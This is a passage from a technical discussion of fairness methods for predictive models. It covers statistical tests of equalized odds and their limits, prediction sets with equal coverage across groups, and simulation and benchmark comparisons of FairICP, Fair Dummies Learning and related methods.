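The bank in the lending example approves 80% of repayers in one group and 60% in the other. Shuffling the group labels among the 90 repayers produces a KPC at least as large as the observed one about 7.5% of the time, so the test does not reject equalized odds at the 5% level. But a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 40 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either no violation or a severe one.

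The rejection rate depends on the size of the sample as well as the violation. Suppose the true approval rates are 80% and 75%, and two thirds of repayers belong to group 1. A standard approximation gives these rejection rates at the 5% level:

| Repayers in the test set | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 90 | 9% |
| 900 | 40% |
| 9,000 | over 99% |

The KPC among repayers is about 0.003 in every row. In Lai and Guan's results, the test rejected a model with a KPC of 0.025 in 80% of splits with 40,000 test cases each, but it rejected a model with a KPC of 0.130 in only 68% of splits with about 800 test cases each. Rejection rates can therefore be used to rank models tested on equally large samples from the same data, but they cannot be compared across datasets. Even a perfectly fair model should have a rejection rate near 5%.

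Romano and colleagues warn that their test can miss violations. They also say they know of no way to certify that a model satisfies equalized odds, or to put a precise bound on the violation, when the outcome is numerical or has several classes. For yes-or-no decisions and a few groups, a developer can do better by reporting a confidence interval for each gap.

### Why continuous outcomes are harder

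Shah and Peters (2018) proved a more basic limit in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Suppose Y is continuous, and a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies equalized odds. Then the test detects any given violation at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random in 5% of cases.

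*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why conditional independence is hard to test. In a fairness version of its example, let D be the thirtieth decimal digit of Y, and let A and Ŷ each equal D plus separate noise. Anyone who records Y to fewer than thirty decimals sees a strong dependence between A and Ŷ that the recorded value does not explain. But the exact value of Y fixes D, so A and Ŷ are independent given Y and equalized odds holds. A test that limits false alarms in such cases cannot reliably detect a real violation that looks the same in the recorded data.

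Shah and Peters show that some violations have a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every fair distribution with the same bounds on its values. The test fails even on these violations because it must keep its false-positive rate low for every fair distribution, and a mixture of many fair distributions can closely resemble a violation.

The theorem requires a continuous Y, though A and Ŷ can be discrete. When Y is discrete, as with loan repayment or reoffending, shuffling A within each outcome class still gives a valid test of equalized odds. Shuffling A across the whole sample gives a valid test of demographic parity. The difficulty arises for equalized odds with continuous outcomes, such as medical costs or crime rates.

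The copy-based test does not contradict the theorem, because the test assumes that the distribution of A given Y is known. With real data, the developer has to assume smoothness or a density model instead. Smoothness is plausible for medical costs, where tiny differences are not expected to matter, but the developer cannot prove it from the test data.

### How such tests fail in practice

Shah and Peters propose a test that uses ordinary regression instead of copies. The developer predicts Ŷ from Y and, separately, A from Y, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. The test is valid in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of cases. Many regression methods can meet this condition when the relationships are smooth.

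Like the covariance penalty in Fair Dummies Learning, this test averages over outcomes, so it misses violations that cancel out. Testing whether the errors are fully independent can instead flag a violation where there is none. If both A and Ŷ vary more when Y is large, their errors are dependent even when A and Ŷ are independent given Y.

The kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI) covers more kinds of dependence by comparing errors for many transformations of A and Ŷ and weighting values of Y differently. It has a reputation for false alarms, which He et al. traced to errors in the regressions on Y. They also proved that a version using the exact conditional averages would be valid and still detect violations.

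Such errors can cause false alarms. Suppose A and Ŷ are independent given Y, both have a variance of 1 given Y, and both regressions predict values that are 0.1 too low for everyone. The product of the errors averages 0.01 instead of 0. This is well within sampling noise with 1,000 cases, but with about 38,000 it reaches the usual threshold for rejection. The regressions also improve with more data, so the outcome depends on whether this average shrinks faster than the sampling noise.

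He and colleagues also found a trade-off in choosing the kernel for Y. A very wide kernel averages over all outcomes and can miss violations that cancel each other out. A kernel chosen to make the test more sensitive finds more violations, but it can also pick out the regions where the regressions are wrong, which leads to more false alarms.

When the outcome Y is complex, such as a written diagnosis, the developer has to condense it into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) shows that conditioning on an embedding does not generally preserve conditional independence. If the embedding drops details of the diagnosis that are related to both A and Ŷ, a model that satisfies equalized odds can appear to violate it. Condensing A or Ŷ is safer, since it can hide a violation but cannot create one. A test cannot reliably confirm that an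 embedding of Y keeps enough information, because this is itself a question of conditional independence.

### Prediction sets with equal coverage

Although nobody can certify equalized odds for a general outcome, a developer can guarantee equalized coverage, as with the prediction ranges for regression. For an outcome with several classes, the range becomes a set of possible classes, C(X, A), such that

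P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | A = a) ≥ 90%

for every group a. Romano and colleagues built such sets for the Nursery data, which contain 12,958 applications in four classes, from "not recommended" to "specifically prioritized". The sensitive attribute is the family's financial standing, which divides the applications into two almost equal groups.

Each model was trained on 60% of the data, with 20% held back for calibration and 20% for testing. Each calibration case gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true class, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. With about 1,296 calibration cases in a group, the group's threshold is the 1,168th smallest score. The prediction set for a new applicant contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold for that applicant's group.

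Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 to an applicant's four possible classes. If the threshold for the applicant's group is 0.85, the set contains the first two classes. If it is 0.93, the set also contains the third.

The guarantee holds because a new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,297 scores in its group, so the probability that it is at or below the threshold is at least 1,168/1,297, or just over 90%. This is true for any model, provided that calibration and new cases are independent draws from the same population. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and coverage with any one set of this size will typically be within a percentage point or two of that average.

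In the experiment, every method's prediction sets had about 90% coverage in both groups. The methods differed in the size of their sets, and smaller sets are more precise. Among the models that appeared to satisfy equalized odds, a neural network trained with Fair Dummies Learning gave the smallest sets.

Equal coverage cannot replace equalized odds, because it conditions on the group but not on the outcome. Prediction sets could contain the true class for 95% of a group's common outcomes and only 50% of its rare ones, and still reach 90% coverage for the group overall.

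A developer can get somewhat closer to equalized odds by setting a separate threshold for each combination of group and outcome class. The prediction set then includes the true class at least 90% of the time for every combination. But each combination needs enough calibration cases, and the groups can still differ in how often their prediction sets include wrong classes.

### Changes after deployment

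All these measurements describe the population behind the test data. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, study what happens when the mix of groups changes. Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and group 1 makes up a share π of the population. The overall rate of positive predictions is

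0.8 × (1 − π) + 0.4 × π = 0.8 − 0.4π.

The slope, 0.4, is the size of the demographic parity violation. A model that satisfies demographic parity has the same overall rate for any mix of groups. Similarly, a model that satisfies equal opportunity has the same rate among people with a positive outcome, whatever the mix of groups among them. In the lending example, one third of repayers belong to group 2, and the bank approves 73% of all repayers. If that share rose to two thirds, the bank would approve 67%.

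Taturyan and colleagues use this idea to train models whose guarantees hold across a range of group mixes, so the developer need not know the future mix. For equal opportunity, they assume that the features keep the same distribution within each combination of group and outcome. Under this assumption, equalized odds also still holds when the mix changes. KPC can still change, as it did when group 2 shrank in the lending example.

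A model that satisfies equalized odds can stop satisfying it when the distribution of features changes within a group. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have held their job for at least three years, and 80% of repayers in both groups meet this rule. A factory that mainly employs group 2 then closes. Its former workers find new jobs and still repay their loans, but only 60% of repayers in group 2 now meet the rule. The true positive rates now differ by 20 points, although the model is the same. Prediction sets calibrated on old cases can lose their coverage in the same way, so the developer has to recalibrate them on recent cases.

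Monitoring for such changes with repeated tests can produce false alarms. If the model stays fair and the tests are independent, a developer who tests at the 5% level every month for two years has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm.

He and Sutherland's method avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets against conditional independence. It starts with wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each new batch of cases. If the model is fair, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the developer can check after every batch and report a violation if it reaches 20. When the violation is clear, the method is designed to gain about 1 per unit staked, so a test that stakes half its wealth each time would pass 20 after eight batches.

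The 5% guarantee is exact only if the method can calculate its expected payoff under conditional independence, but in practice it has to estimate this payoff from earlier cases. In He and Sutherland's experiments, which included fairness tasks, their method raised far fewer false alarms than earlier sequential tests that assume a known distribution, and it still detected most violations.

Equalized odds is also difficult to monitor because the outcomes arrive late or not at all. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It therefore cannot use its own records to calculate the approval rate among applicants who would repay, unless it approves some applicants at random or finds another source for the missing outcomes.

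## What simulations with a known answer show

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distribution of Y given A. On real data, the true distribution is unknown, so a developer cannot tell exactly how good a comparison copy is. Lai and Guan used simulations to check whether inverse conditional permutation (ICP) makes better copies than conditional permutation (CP), and whether better copies lead to better predictors.

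### How close the copies come to the truth

The first experiment compares the copies without training any predictor. Each simulated dataset has 200 people. The outcome is a weighted sum of 1, 5 or 10 attributes plus normal noise, and up to 100 further attributes have no effect on it. Lai and Guan make the attributes by drawing values from a mixture of two exponential distributions, one with ten times the mean of the other, and combining these values linearly. The attributes are therefore skewed and correlated.

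For ICP, Lai and Guan estimate the density of Y given A with the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. For CP, they estimate the density of A given Y with the graphical lasso, which treats the outcome and all the attributes as jointly normal and applies a similar penalty to the inverse of their covariance matrix.

The simulation then compares the probabilities each method gives to the possible orderings with those under the true density. With 200 people there are about 8 × 10³⁷⁴ orderings, so the comparison covers only the original order and the 19,900 orderings that swap two people. Over 20 trials per setting, ICP had a smaller total variation distance from the truth than CP, and it stayed much closer as the number of attributes grew.

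The sampler builds its copies from single swaps, so it makes sense to check them. But a small total variation distance over single swaps does not guarantee a good copy of the whole dataset, because small errors in many swaps can add up to a large one. Suppose the correct probability of swapping is 12% for each of 100 separate pairs, and a method uses 15%. The distance is 0.03 for one pair, but about 0.34 for all 100 pairs together.

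### Where the advantage of ICP comes from

The number of parameters explains less than it seems to. With 110 attributes, a normal model of A given Y has 6,325 parameters, while one of Y given A has 112, but most of the extra parameters describe how the attributes vary together, and they affect the orderings less than their number suggests.

Suppose A given Y is normal with mean a + bY and covariance matrix S. In the odds of swapping persons i and j, every term that involves only attributes or only outcomes cancels, which leaves

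odds = exp(−(A_j − A_i)ᵀ S⁻¹b (Y_j − Y_i)).

If Y given A is normal with slopes β and noise variance σ², the odds are

exp(−(A_j − A_i)ᵀ β (Y_j − Y_i) / σ²).

In any jointly normal model, S⁻¹b equals β/σ². A developer who computes both quantities from the same sample covariance matrix, without a lasso penalty, therefore gets identical probabilities from CP and ICP. This holds for any number of attributes, even if they are skewed. In the first version of their paper, Lai and Guan used ordinary least squares for both methods when there was only one attribute, so the two should coincide there.

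The difference between CP and ICP in the linear experiment must therefore come from the penalties. The lasso suits this generator because at most 10 of the 110 coefficients are nonzero, and cross-validation tunes its penalty for predicting Y. The graphical lasso applies one penalty to the relationships among all the variables. Most of those relationships are probably nonzero here, since the attributes are mixtures of the same underlying values, and the penalty distorts them all, including the link between A and Y.

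ICP still has the practical advantage that it can use a well-tuned regression, but estimating the covariance matrix differently might have narrowed the gap considerably.

Lai and Guan repeated the comparison with masked autoregressive flows, their default neural density models. ICP was again closer to the truth than CP, but both methods did worse than with the linear models. This is unsurprising, because the true relationship is linear and 200 cases are few for a neural network. With a small dataset, a simple regression is worth trying before a flow.

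### Two simulations that train a predictor

The second experiment tests whether better copies improve the trained model. In Simulation 1, each of K attributes influences one feature, and K other features are independent of the attributes:

X\*_k = √w A_k + √(1 − w) e_k

Y = (X\*_1 + … + X\*_K) + (X′_1 + … + X′_K) + ε.

The e_k and X′_k are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε is normal noise with variance σ². The number w sets how strongly the features X\* depend on the attributes. Lai and Guan use w = 0.6 for weak dependence and w = 0.9 for strong dependence, with K equal to 1, 5 or 10.

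In Simulation 2, only the first attribute matters:

X\* = √w A₁ + √(1 − w) e

Y = X\* + X′ + ε.

The other K attributes have no effect on the outcome and only make the density harder to estimate. Training protects all K + 1 attributes, but the evaluation measures dependence on A₁ alone.

In both simulations, the predictor is a linear model that receives the features but not the attributes, and the discriminator is a neural network. Each setting is run 100 times, with 500 training cases and 400 test cases per run. Lai and Guan compare four versions.

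| Version | How it makes copies | Density it uses |
|---|---|---|
| FairICP | Reorders the observed attributes | Y given A, estimated |
| FairCP | Reorders the observed attributes | A given Y, estimated |
| Fair Dummies Learning (FDL) | Draws new attributes | A given Y, estimated |
| Oracle | Reorders the observed attributes | Y given A, true |

All four methods use the same kind of predictor and discriminator and the same search over training settings. FairICP and FairCP therefore differ only in which density they use, while FairCP and FDL differ in whether they permute the sensitive attribute or draw new values of it. The gap between FairICP and the oracle shows how much worse the results get when the density of Y given A is estimated rather than known.

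### The best fair predictor, worked out by hand

A simplified version of Simulation 2 has an exact solution, as the two-group linear example does. Let A be a single normal attribute, and let A, X\*, X′ and ε each have mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome Y = X\* + X′ + ε then has variance 3.

Without a fairness condition, the best prediction is X\* + X′. Its only error is the noise, so its mean squared error is 1.0. It violates equalized odds because, among people with the same outcome, those with a higher A tend to have a higher X\* and a higher prediction.

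For a prediction Ŷ = b\*X\* + b′X′, the covariance with A given Y is

cov(Ŷ, A) − cov(Ŷ, Y) cov(A, Y) / var(Y) = √w [b\* − (b\* + b′)/3].

This is zero only if b′ = 2b\*, so equalized odds requires twice as much weight on X′ as on X\*. People with the same outcome have the same total X\* + X′ + ε, so if X\* is higher by 1, X′ + ε must be lower by 1. Because X′ and ε have equal variances, each is lower by 1/2 on average. Giving X′ twice the weight of X\* therefore exactly offsets the rise in X\*.

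Zero covariance implies independence here, though it does not in general. Given Y and X\*, X′ is normal with mean (Y − X\*)/2 and variance 1/2, so the sum X\* + 2X′ is normal with mean Y and variance 2, whatever the value of X\*. Since A can affect the prediction only through X\*, the prediction is independent of A given Y. This holds for any distribution of A, so the same weights satisfy equalized odds when A is skewed.

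It remains to choose the scale. With Ŷ = b(X\* + 2X′), the mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + (1 − 2b)² + 1.

The minimum error is 0.16 + 0.04 + 1 = 1.2, at b = 0.6, where the prediction is 0.6X\* + 1.2X′. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) proves that, for jointly normal data and squared error, the best predictor under equalized odds is linear, so a more flexible model could not improve on 1.2 in this example. The theorem does not apply to skewed attributes, and a nonlinear predictor might do better there.

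A developer might instead drop X\*, the only feature that depends on A, and predict with X′ alone. This satisfies demographic parity, because X′ is independent of A. But it violates equalized odds, because among people with the same outcome, those with a higher A tend to have a lower X′. The covariance between X′ and A given Y is −√w/3.

The table compares these predictions. The squared partial correlation is what kernel partial correlation (KPC) measures here if the kernel is linear.

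| Prediction | Mean squared error | Squared partial correlation, w = 0.6 | Squared partial correlation, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X\* + X′ | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.214 |
| 0.8X\* + 1.1X′ | 1.05 | 0.032 | 0.055 |
| 0.6X\* + 1.2X′ | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| X′ | 2.00 | 0.125 | 0.214 |

Dropping X\* doubles the error and reverses the direction of the equalized odds violation without changing its size. The prediction in the second row is halfway between the unconstrained and fair predictions. It removes about three quarters of the measured dependence and adds a quarter as much error as the fair prediction does.

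The added error is 0.2 whether dependence is weak or strong, because w does not appear in the condition b′ = 2b\*. When dependence is weak, a developer accepts the same added error to remove a smaller violation, and so has more reason to stop early.

The loss of accuracy depends on the noise. For noise variance σ², equalized odds requires the weight on X′ to be 1 + σ² times the weight on X\*. Without noise, the perfect prediction X\* + X′ satisfies equalized odds, so no accuracy is lost.

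### The trade-off curves

Lai and Guan trained each version with different penalty weights μ and plotted prediction loss against KPC. All four curves start at ordinary linear regression, where μ = 0, and move towards smaller violations and higher losses as μ increases, as in the first three rows of the table.

FairICP stayed very close to the oracle in both simulations. As the number of attributes grew, it had a lower loss than FDL and FairCP at the same KPC. FairCP also permutes the observed attributes, so permuting alone cannot explain FairICP's advantage over FDL. The results for weak dependence were similar. The first version of the paper, which did not include FairCP, showed a wider lead for FairICP over FDL in Simulation 2 than in Simulation 1, and a small gap between FairICP and the oracle with ten attributes.

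The curves for different values of K in Simulation 1 are not comparable, because K changes the prediction problem as well as the density estimation. For example, if the attributes are independent, all features have variance 1, and the noise variance stays at 1, the fair predictor puts 1 + 1/K times as much weight on each X′ as on each X\*.

| Number of attributes K | Added squared error under equalized odds | Squared partial correlation without the condition, w = 0.9 |
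|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.214 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.038 |

With more attributes, noise makes up a smaller part of the outcome, so both the violation and the accuracy lost by removing it fall. Lai and Guan do not give a value for σ², so readers cannot do this calculation for their settings. The effect of adding attributes is easier to interpret in Simulation 2, because the added attributes are irrelevant and do not change the best fair predictor.

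Lai and Guan also used the simulations to check KPC as a measure of fairness. They plotted a second set of curves with the rejection rate of their copy-based test in place of KPC, using the true density to make the copies. The methods compared similarly in both sets, which they take as support for using KPC on real data. This support is limited because the test uses KPC as its statistic, so neither set would show a violation that KPC misses.

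Because the predictors are linear, a researcher could check more independently how far they are from equalized odds by looking directly at their weights. In Simulation 2, for example, the researcher could compare the ratio of the two weights with 1 + σ².

### What these designs can establish

The most secure result is that FairICP performed similarly to the oracle, which shows that errors in the estimated density of Y given A did little harm to the trained predictor, at least for this kind of data. It does not show that the predictor was close to the best possible one. The oracle knows the true density, but it still trains against a discriminator and may lose more accuracy than equalized odds requires, as Romano and colleagues' penalised linear model did in the two-group example. Plotting the best possible curve too would have separated this excess loss from the loss that equalized odds requires.

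The comparison with FairCP and FDL is less secure, because the simulated data suit ICP. In both simulations, the outcome Y given the attributes A is exactly normal, with a mean that is linear in A and a constant variance. The flows have a single step, which treats its output as normal given its inputs. This assumption is correct for Y given A. For A given Y, the flow has to represent several skewed attributes, and the assumption is wrong for at least the first of them.

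The size of the networks may also have favoured ICP. Lai and Guan give each flow one hidden layer with twice as many nodes as there are conditioning variables. Taken literally, this rule gives 20 nodes to the flow that predicts one outcome from ten attributes and 2 to the flow that predicts the attributes from the outcome. FairCP and FDL may have fallen behind partly because their density model was too small. On real data, Lai and Guan used larger flows with the same hidden layers in both directions. Doing the same in the simulations would have made them a fairer test.

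All the simulated attributes are continuous, too, so the simulations do not test mixtures such as sex, race and age.

### A generator that would favour conditional permutation

Simulated data favour CP only if the distribution of A given Y is simple and the distribution of Y given A is complicated. Making A a linear function of Y plus normal noise is not enough. If both methods use unpenalised linear regression, they still give the same orderings, for the reason shown above.

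A curved relationship works better. Suppose Y is a patient's change in weight, which is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and older patients tend to have larger changes in both directions. In suitable units, let Y² be approximately normal with mean 10 and variance 9, and let

A = Y² + noise,

where the noise is normal with variance 9. Given Y, the attribute is normal with mean Y², so a flow for A given Y only has to learn one smooth curve. Given A, the outcome has two peaks, one for gains and one for losses. The best fit for a flow of the basic kind is a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5 + A/2.

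Take two patients who both gained weight, one with Y² = 7 and A = 7, the other with Y² = 13 and A = 13. The correct odds of swapping their attributes are

exp(−(13 − 7)(13 − 7) / 9) = e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018,

a probability of about 2%. The fitted normal distributions have variances of 8.5 and 11.5, which gives odds of

exp(−½ × (13 − 7) × (1/8.5 − 1/11.5)) ≈ 0.91,

a probability of about 48%. CP would therefore almost always leave these two patients' attributes in place, while ICP would swap them nearly half the time.

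Adding attributes might not help ICP. If ten attributes each equal Y² plus separate noise, CP needs ten simple regressions, and the distribution of Y given A still has two peaks.

In this example, ICP's copies are too weakly related to the outcome, so training would reduce accuracy to remove a link between Ŷ and A that the outcome explains. Checking the fitted density against held-out outcomes would reveal the problem before training, since the two peaks would be easy to see.

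## What repeated splits of real data show

With real data, researchers can judge a method only by its predictions on cases it was not trained on, and a single split into training and test data can favour one method by luck. Romano and colleagues, and Lai and Guan, therefore split each dataset at random many times, retrain every method on each split, and average the test results.

### The six datasets

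| Dataset | Cases | Outcome | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Violent crimes per head | Population shares of one or three racial minorities, or a yes-or-no version |
| MEPS (2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey) | 15,656 people | Use of medical services | Race (white or non-white) |
| Nursery | 12,958 applications | Four priority classes | Family's financial standing |
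| ACSIncome | 100,000 people, sampled from 1.6 million | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race (Black or non-Black) and age |
| Adult | 48,842 people | Income above $50,000 | Sex and race |
| COMPAS | 5,278 defendants | Reoffending | Sex and race (white or non-white) |

Each dataset has weaknesses that limit what a good result on it shows. In the crime data, each case is a community and the outcome is reported crime, so Petrulionyte and colleagues warn against reading the results as claims about fairness to individuals. The yes-or-no version of the attribute also discards a lot of information. Romano and colleagues separate the 784 communities where more than 10% of residents are African American from the other 1,210, so communities with 11% and 90% fall in the same group.

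COMPAS has the most serious defects. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, left it out of a large comparison because earlier work had found measurement biases and label leakage (features containing information about the outcome that a real user would not have yet). They prefer ACSIncome, which draws on the 2018 American Community Survey, to the much older Adult data.

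Nursery's creators generated the dataset from a decision model for ranking applications rather than sampling real families. It originally listed every possible combination of eight features exactly once, so financial standing is almost unrelated to the other seven. A model that cannot use financial standing therefore satisfies demographic parity almost automatically, but it can still violate equalized odds because financial standing affects the ranking. With financial standing as an input, a model could in principle predict every class correctly and so satisfy equalized odds without losing accuracy. Accuracy losses on Nursery are therefore a poor guide to losses on real admissions data.

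### The 2020 experiments

Romano and colleagues compared Fair Dummies Learning (FDL) with adversarial debiasing and the penalty based on HGR maximal correlation on three datasets: MEPS, Communities and Crime, and Nursery. They used each method to train a linear model and a small neural network. They split each dataset 20 times, with 60% for training, 20% for fitting the model used in their test of equalized odds, and 20% for evaluation.

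On the two regression tasks, the ordinary models had small p-values, while the penalised models had p-values spread between 0 and 1, as fair models would. The penalised models had slightly larger errors than the ordinary ones, and FDL did a little better than the other two methods. The root mean squared errors (RMSE) ranged roughly from 0.88 to 0.97 on MEPS and from 0.14 to 0.20 on the crime data.

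A constant prediction is a useful baseline for the crime figures. In the experiments of Xi and Yu, linear regression on the same dataset had a mean squared error of 0.020 and explained 63% of the variance, so predicting the average for every community would give an RMSE of √(0.020 / 0.37) ≈ 0.23. All the models in the 2020 comparison beat this baseline, though the worst was only slightly better.

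Enforcing equalized odds raised the error rate considerably on the Nursery dataset. Linear adversarial debiasing still appeared to violate equalized odds, and FDL was the most accurate of the methods that appeared to satisfy it.

These results show that FDL can compete with the two older methods when there is one binary attribute. They are weaker evidence that the penalised models were fair. Each evaluation on the crime data used only about 399 communities, and with so few, p-values can be widely spread even if a moderate violation remains. The 2020 experiments also compare only one setting per method, so a method may have a slightly lower error only because its setting allowed a slightly larger violation.

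### The FairICP comparison

Lai and Guan split the data 100 times, using 60% of the cases for training and 40% for testing. The predictor was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 nodes. They chose the penalty weights to give similar values of kernel partial correlation (KPC).

The table gives their full results. Loss is mean squared error for the crime data and misclassification rate for the other datasets, with the standard deviation across splits in brackets. GerryFair is the subgroup method of Kearns and colleagues, and "reduction" is the exponentiated-gradient reduction.

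| Task and method | Loss | KPC | Rejection rate | DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crime, one race** | | | | |
| Ordinary model | 0.340 (0.039) | 0.130 | 68% | – |
| FairICP | 0.386 (0.045) | 0.016 | 10% | – |
| HGR | 0.386 (0.044) | 0.026 | 16% | – |
| FDL | 0.402 (0.046) | 0.023 | 17% | – |
| **Crime, three races** | | | | |
| Ordinary model | 0.340 (0.039) | 0.259 | 100% | – |
| FairICP | 0.418 (0.047) | 0.054 | 37% | – |
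| HGR | 0.596 (0.050) | 0.068 | 48% | – |
| FDL | 0.621 (0.48) | 0.058 | 37% | – |
| **ACSIncome** | | | | |
| Ordinary model | 0.210 (0.003) | 0.073 | 100% | – |
| FairICP | 0.215 (0.003) | 0.025 | 80% | – |
| HGR | 0.220 (0.004) | 0.021 | 82% | – |
| GerryFair | 0.262 (0.004) | 0.050 | 100% | – |
| **Adult** | | | | |
| Ordinary model | 0.155 (0.004) | 0.042 | 93% | 0.431 |
| FairICP | 0.159 (0.003) | 0.010 | 13% | 0.212 |
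| HGR | 0.165 (0.004) | 0.006 | 10% | 0.198 |
| FDL | 0.161 (0.005) | 0.011 | 26% | 0.251 |
| GerryFair | 0.187 (0.004) | 0.031 | 78% | 0.298 |
| Reduction | 0.161 (0.004) | 0.005 | 15% | 0.212 |
| **COMPAS** | | | | |
| Ordinary model | 0.336 (0.01) | 0.046 | 41% | 0.858 |
| FairICP | 0.402 (0.02) | 0.008 | 4% | 0.471 |
| HGR | 0.443 (0.04) | 0.008 | 6% | 0.459 |
| FDL | 0.417 (0.03) | 0.008 | 11% | 0.421 |
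| GerryFair | 0.438 (0.07) | 0.020 | 14% | 0.368 |
| Reduction | 0.400 (0.02) | 0.002 | 5% | 0.460 |

FairICP has its clearest advantage on the crime data with three continuous attributes, the African American, Hispanic and Asian shares of the population. Its loss is 0.418, compared with 0.596 for HGR and 0.621 for FDL, and its KPC is slightly lower than theirs. With only the African American share, the losses are close, at 0.386 for FairICP and HGR and 0.402 for FDL. This pattern fits the argument for inverse conditional permutation, which should help most when the attributes are hard to model jointly.

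The ordinary model is the same in both versions of the crime task, but its KPC rises from 0.130 to 0.259 when measured against all three attributes. Evaluating it on one race alone would have missed much of the dependence.

HGR may have done poorly with three attributes because of how its penalty was extended, rather than because of the quality of copies. Mary and colleagues designed the penalty for one attribute, and Lai and Guan averaged it over the three. The averaged penalty probably needs a very large weight before it also removes the joint dependence, and by then the model has lost a lot of accuracy. FairICP therefore beat an improvised extension of HGR, not a version built for several attributes.

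The reduction does about as well as FairICP on Adult and COMPAS, where both attributes are binary. On Adult its loss is 0.161, compared with 0.159 for FairICP, and its KPC is half as large. On COMPAS it has a slightly lower loss and a lower KPC. The reduction's KPC may not be fully comparable with the others, because it mixes classifiers that output decisions instead of probabilities. But DEO, which depends only on decisions, is the same for both methods on Adult and nearly the same on COMPAS.

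Several comparisons on the two income datasets are not matched closely enough to show which method is better. HGR has a higher loss than FairICP on both datasets, but it also removes more dependence. Comparing them at the same KPC requires the trade-off curves, which Lai and Guan plot. They conclude that FairICP offers the better trade-off overall, and they found similar results with linear predictors.

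GerryFair looks weak throughout, but Lai and Guan set it to equalise false positive rates across subgroups, which leaves differences in true positive rates unpenalised.

### What the fairness columns can and cannot tell

On ACSIncome, the test still rejects equalized odds for FairICP in 80% of splits, compared with about 5% for a perfectly fair model. Even small violations are detectable with 40,000 test cases, and FairICP had reduced KPC by about two thirds, but it did not achieve equalized odds. On the crime data with three attributes, FairICP's rejection rate is 37%, also far above 5%, even though each test set has only about 800 communities.

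On COMPAS, the test rejects the ordinary model in only 41% of splits, although that model's DEO of 0.858 is the largest in the table. Because the test misses this violation in most splits, FairICP's rejection rate of 4% is weak evidence that FairICP removed it.

Rejection rates may also be biased slightly in FairICP's favour, because its training and the test can share errors in the estimated density. On Adult, the reduction's KPC is half of FairICP's, but its rejection rate is slightly higher, at 15% against 13%. Shared errors could cause this, as could greater variation in KPC between splits.

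The measures also rank the methods differently. On COMPAS, GerryFair has the highest KPC of the five fairness methods and the lowest DEO. FairICP, HGR and FDL have the same KPC to three decimals, but their DEO ranges from 0.421 to 0.471. Averaged over the eight combinations of race, sex and outcome, FairICP's gap is about 6 percentage points, down from 11 for the ordinary model. On Adult, the gap falls from about 5 points to just under 3. Neither measure shows which group the remaining violation affects, so anyone concerned with decisions for particular groups needs to see the eight gaps themselves.

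### How much predictive value the methods give up

An increase in loss of 0.05 can be trivial or severe, depending on how much better than guessing the ordinary model was. A natural reference is a constant prediction, which satisfies equalized odds but is useless. The share of predictive value that a method gives up is then

(method's loss − ordinary loss) / (constant's loss − ordinary loss).

For a yes-or-no outcome, the best constant prediction is the more common class, and its error rate is the share of people in the other class. That share is about 24% in Adult and 37% in the national ACSIncome data (people earning more than $50,000), and about 47% in this version of COMPAS (defendants who reoffended). For the crime data, Lai and Guan seem to have scaled the outcome to a variance of 1, which would make the best constant's loss 1. Their ordinary model would then explain 66% of the variance,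 close to the 63% that Xi and Yu report.

| Share of predictive value given up | FairICP | HGR | FDL | GerryFair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, one race | 7% | 7% | 9% | – | – |
| Crime, three races | 12% | 39% | 43% | – | – |
| ACSIncome | 3% | 6% | – | 33% | – |
| Adult | 5% | 12% | 7% | 38% | 7% |
| COMPAS | 49% | 80% | 60% | 76% | 48% |

On Adult and ACSIncome, a developer can remove most of the measured dependence and keep nearly all of the model's accuracy gain over a constant prediction. On COMPAS, even the two best methods lose about half of that gain. The ordinary model was only 13 percentage points more accurate than a constant prediction, and FairICP loses nearly 7 of those points.

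Some of the accuracy lost on COMPAS may be avoidable. All the methods except GerryFair reached a KPC of 0.008 or less, and the last steps towards independence tend to add the most error, so a developer who accepted a KPC of 0.02 might lose much less accuracy. The labels also record arrests rather than crimes, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect how well the model predicted policing.

These percentages compare only average losses. A bank that loses far more from a bad loan than from rejecting a good one would need to weight the two kinds of error before working out what it gives up.

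### Reading the spread across splits

The standard deviations in the table measure how much the loss varies between splits. On the crime data with one race, they are about 0.045, almost three times the 0.016 difference between FairICP and FDL. That difference could still be real, because a split with several unusual cities in the test set will raise the loss of every method. It is therefore more useful to look at the difference between two methods on the same split. The standard deviation of this difference, S, can be much smaller than that of either loss.

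It is tempting to divide S by √100 = 10 to get the standard error of the average difference. That would be right for 100 independent datasets, but the splits reuse the same rows. Two random 60/40 splits share on average 60% of their training cases and 40% of their test cases. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a widely used correction in 2003, which for J splits gives

variance of the average difference ≈ (1/J + n_test / n_train) × S².

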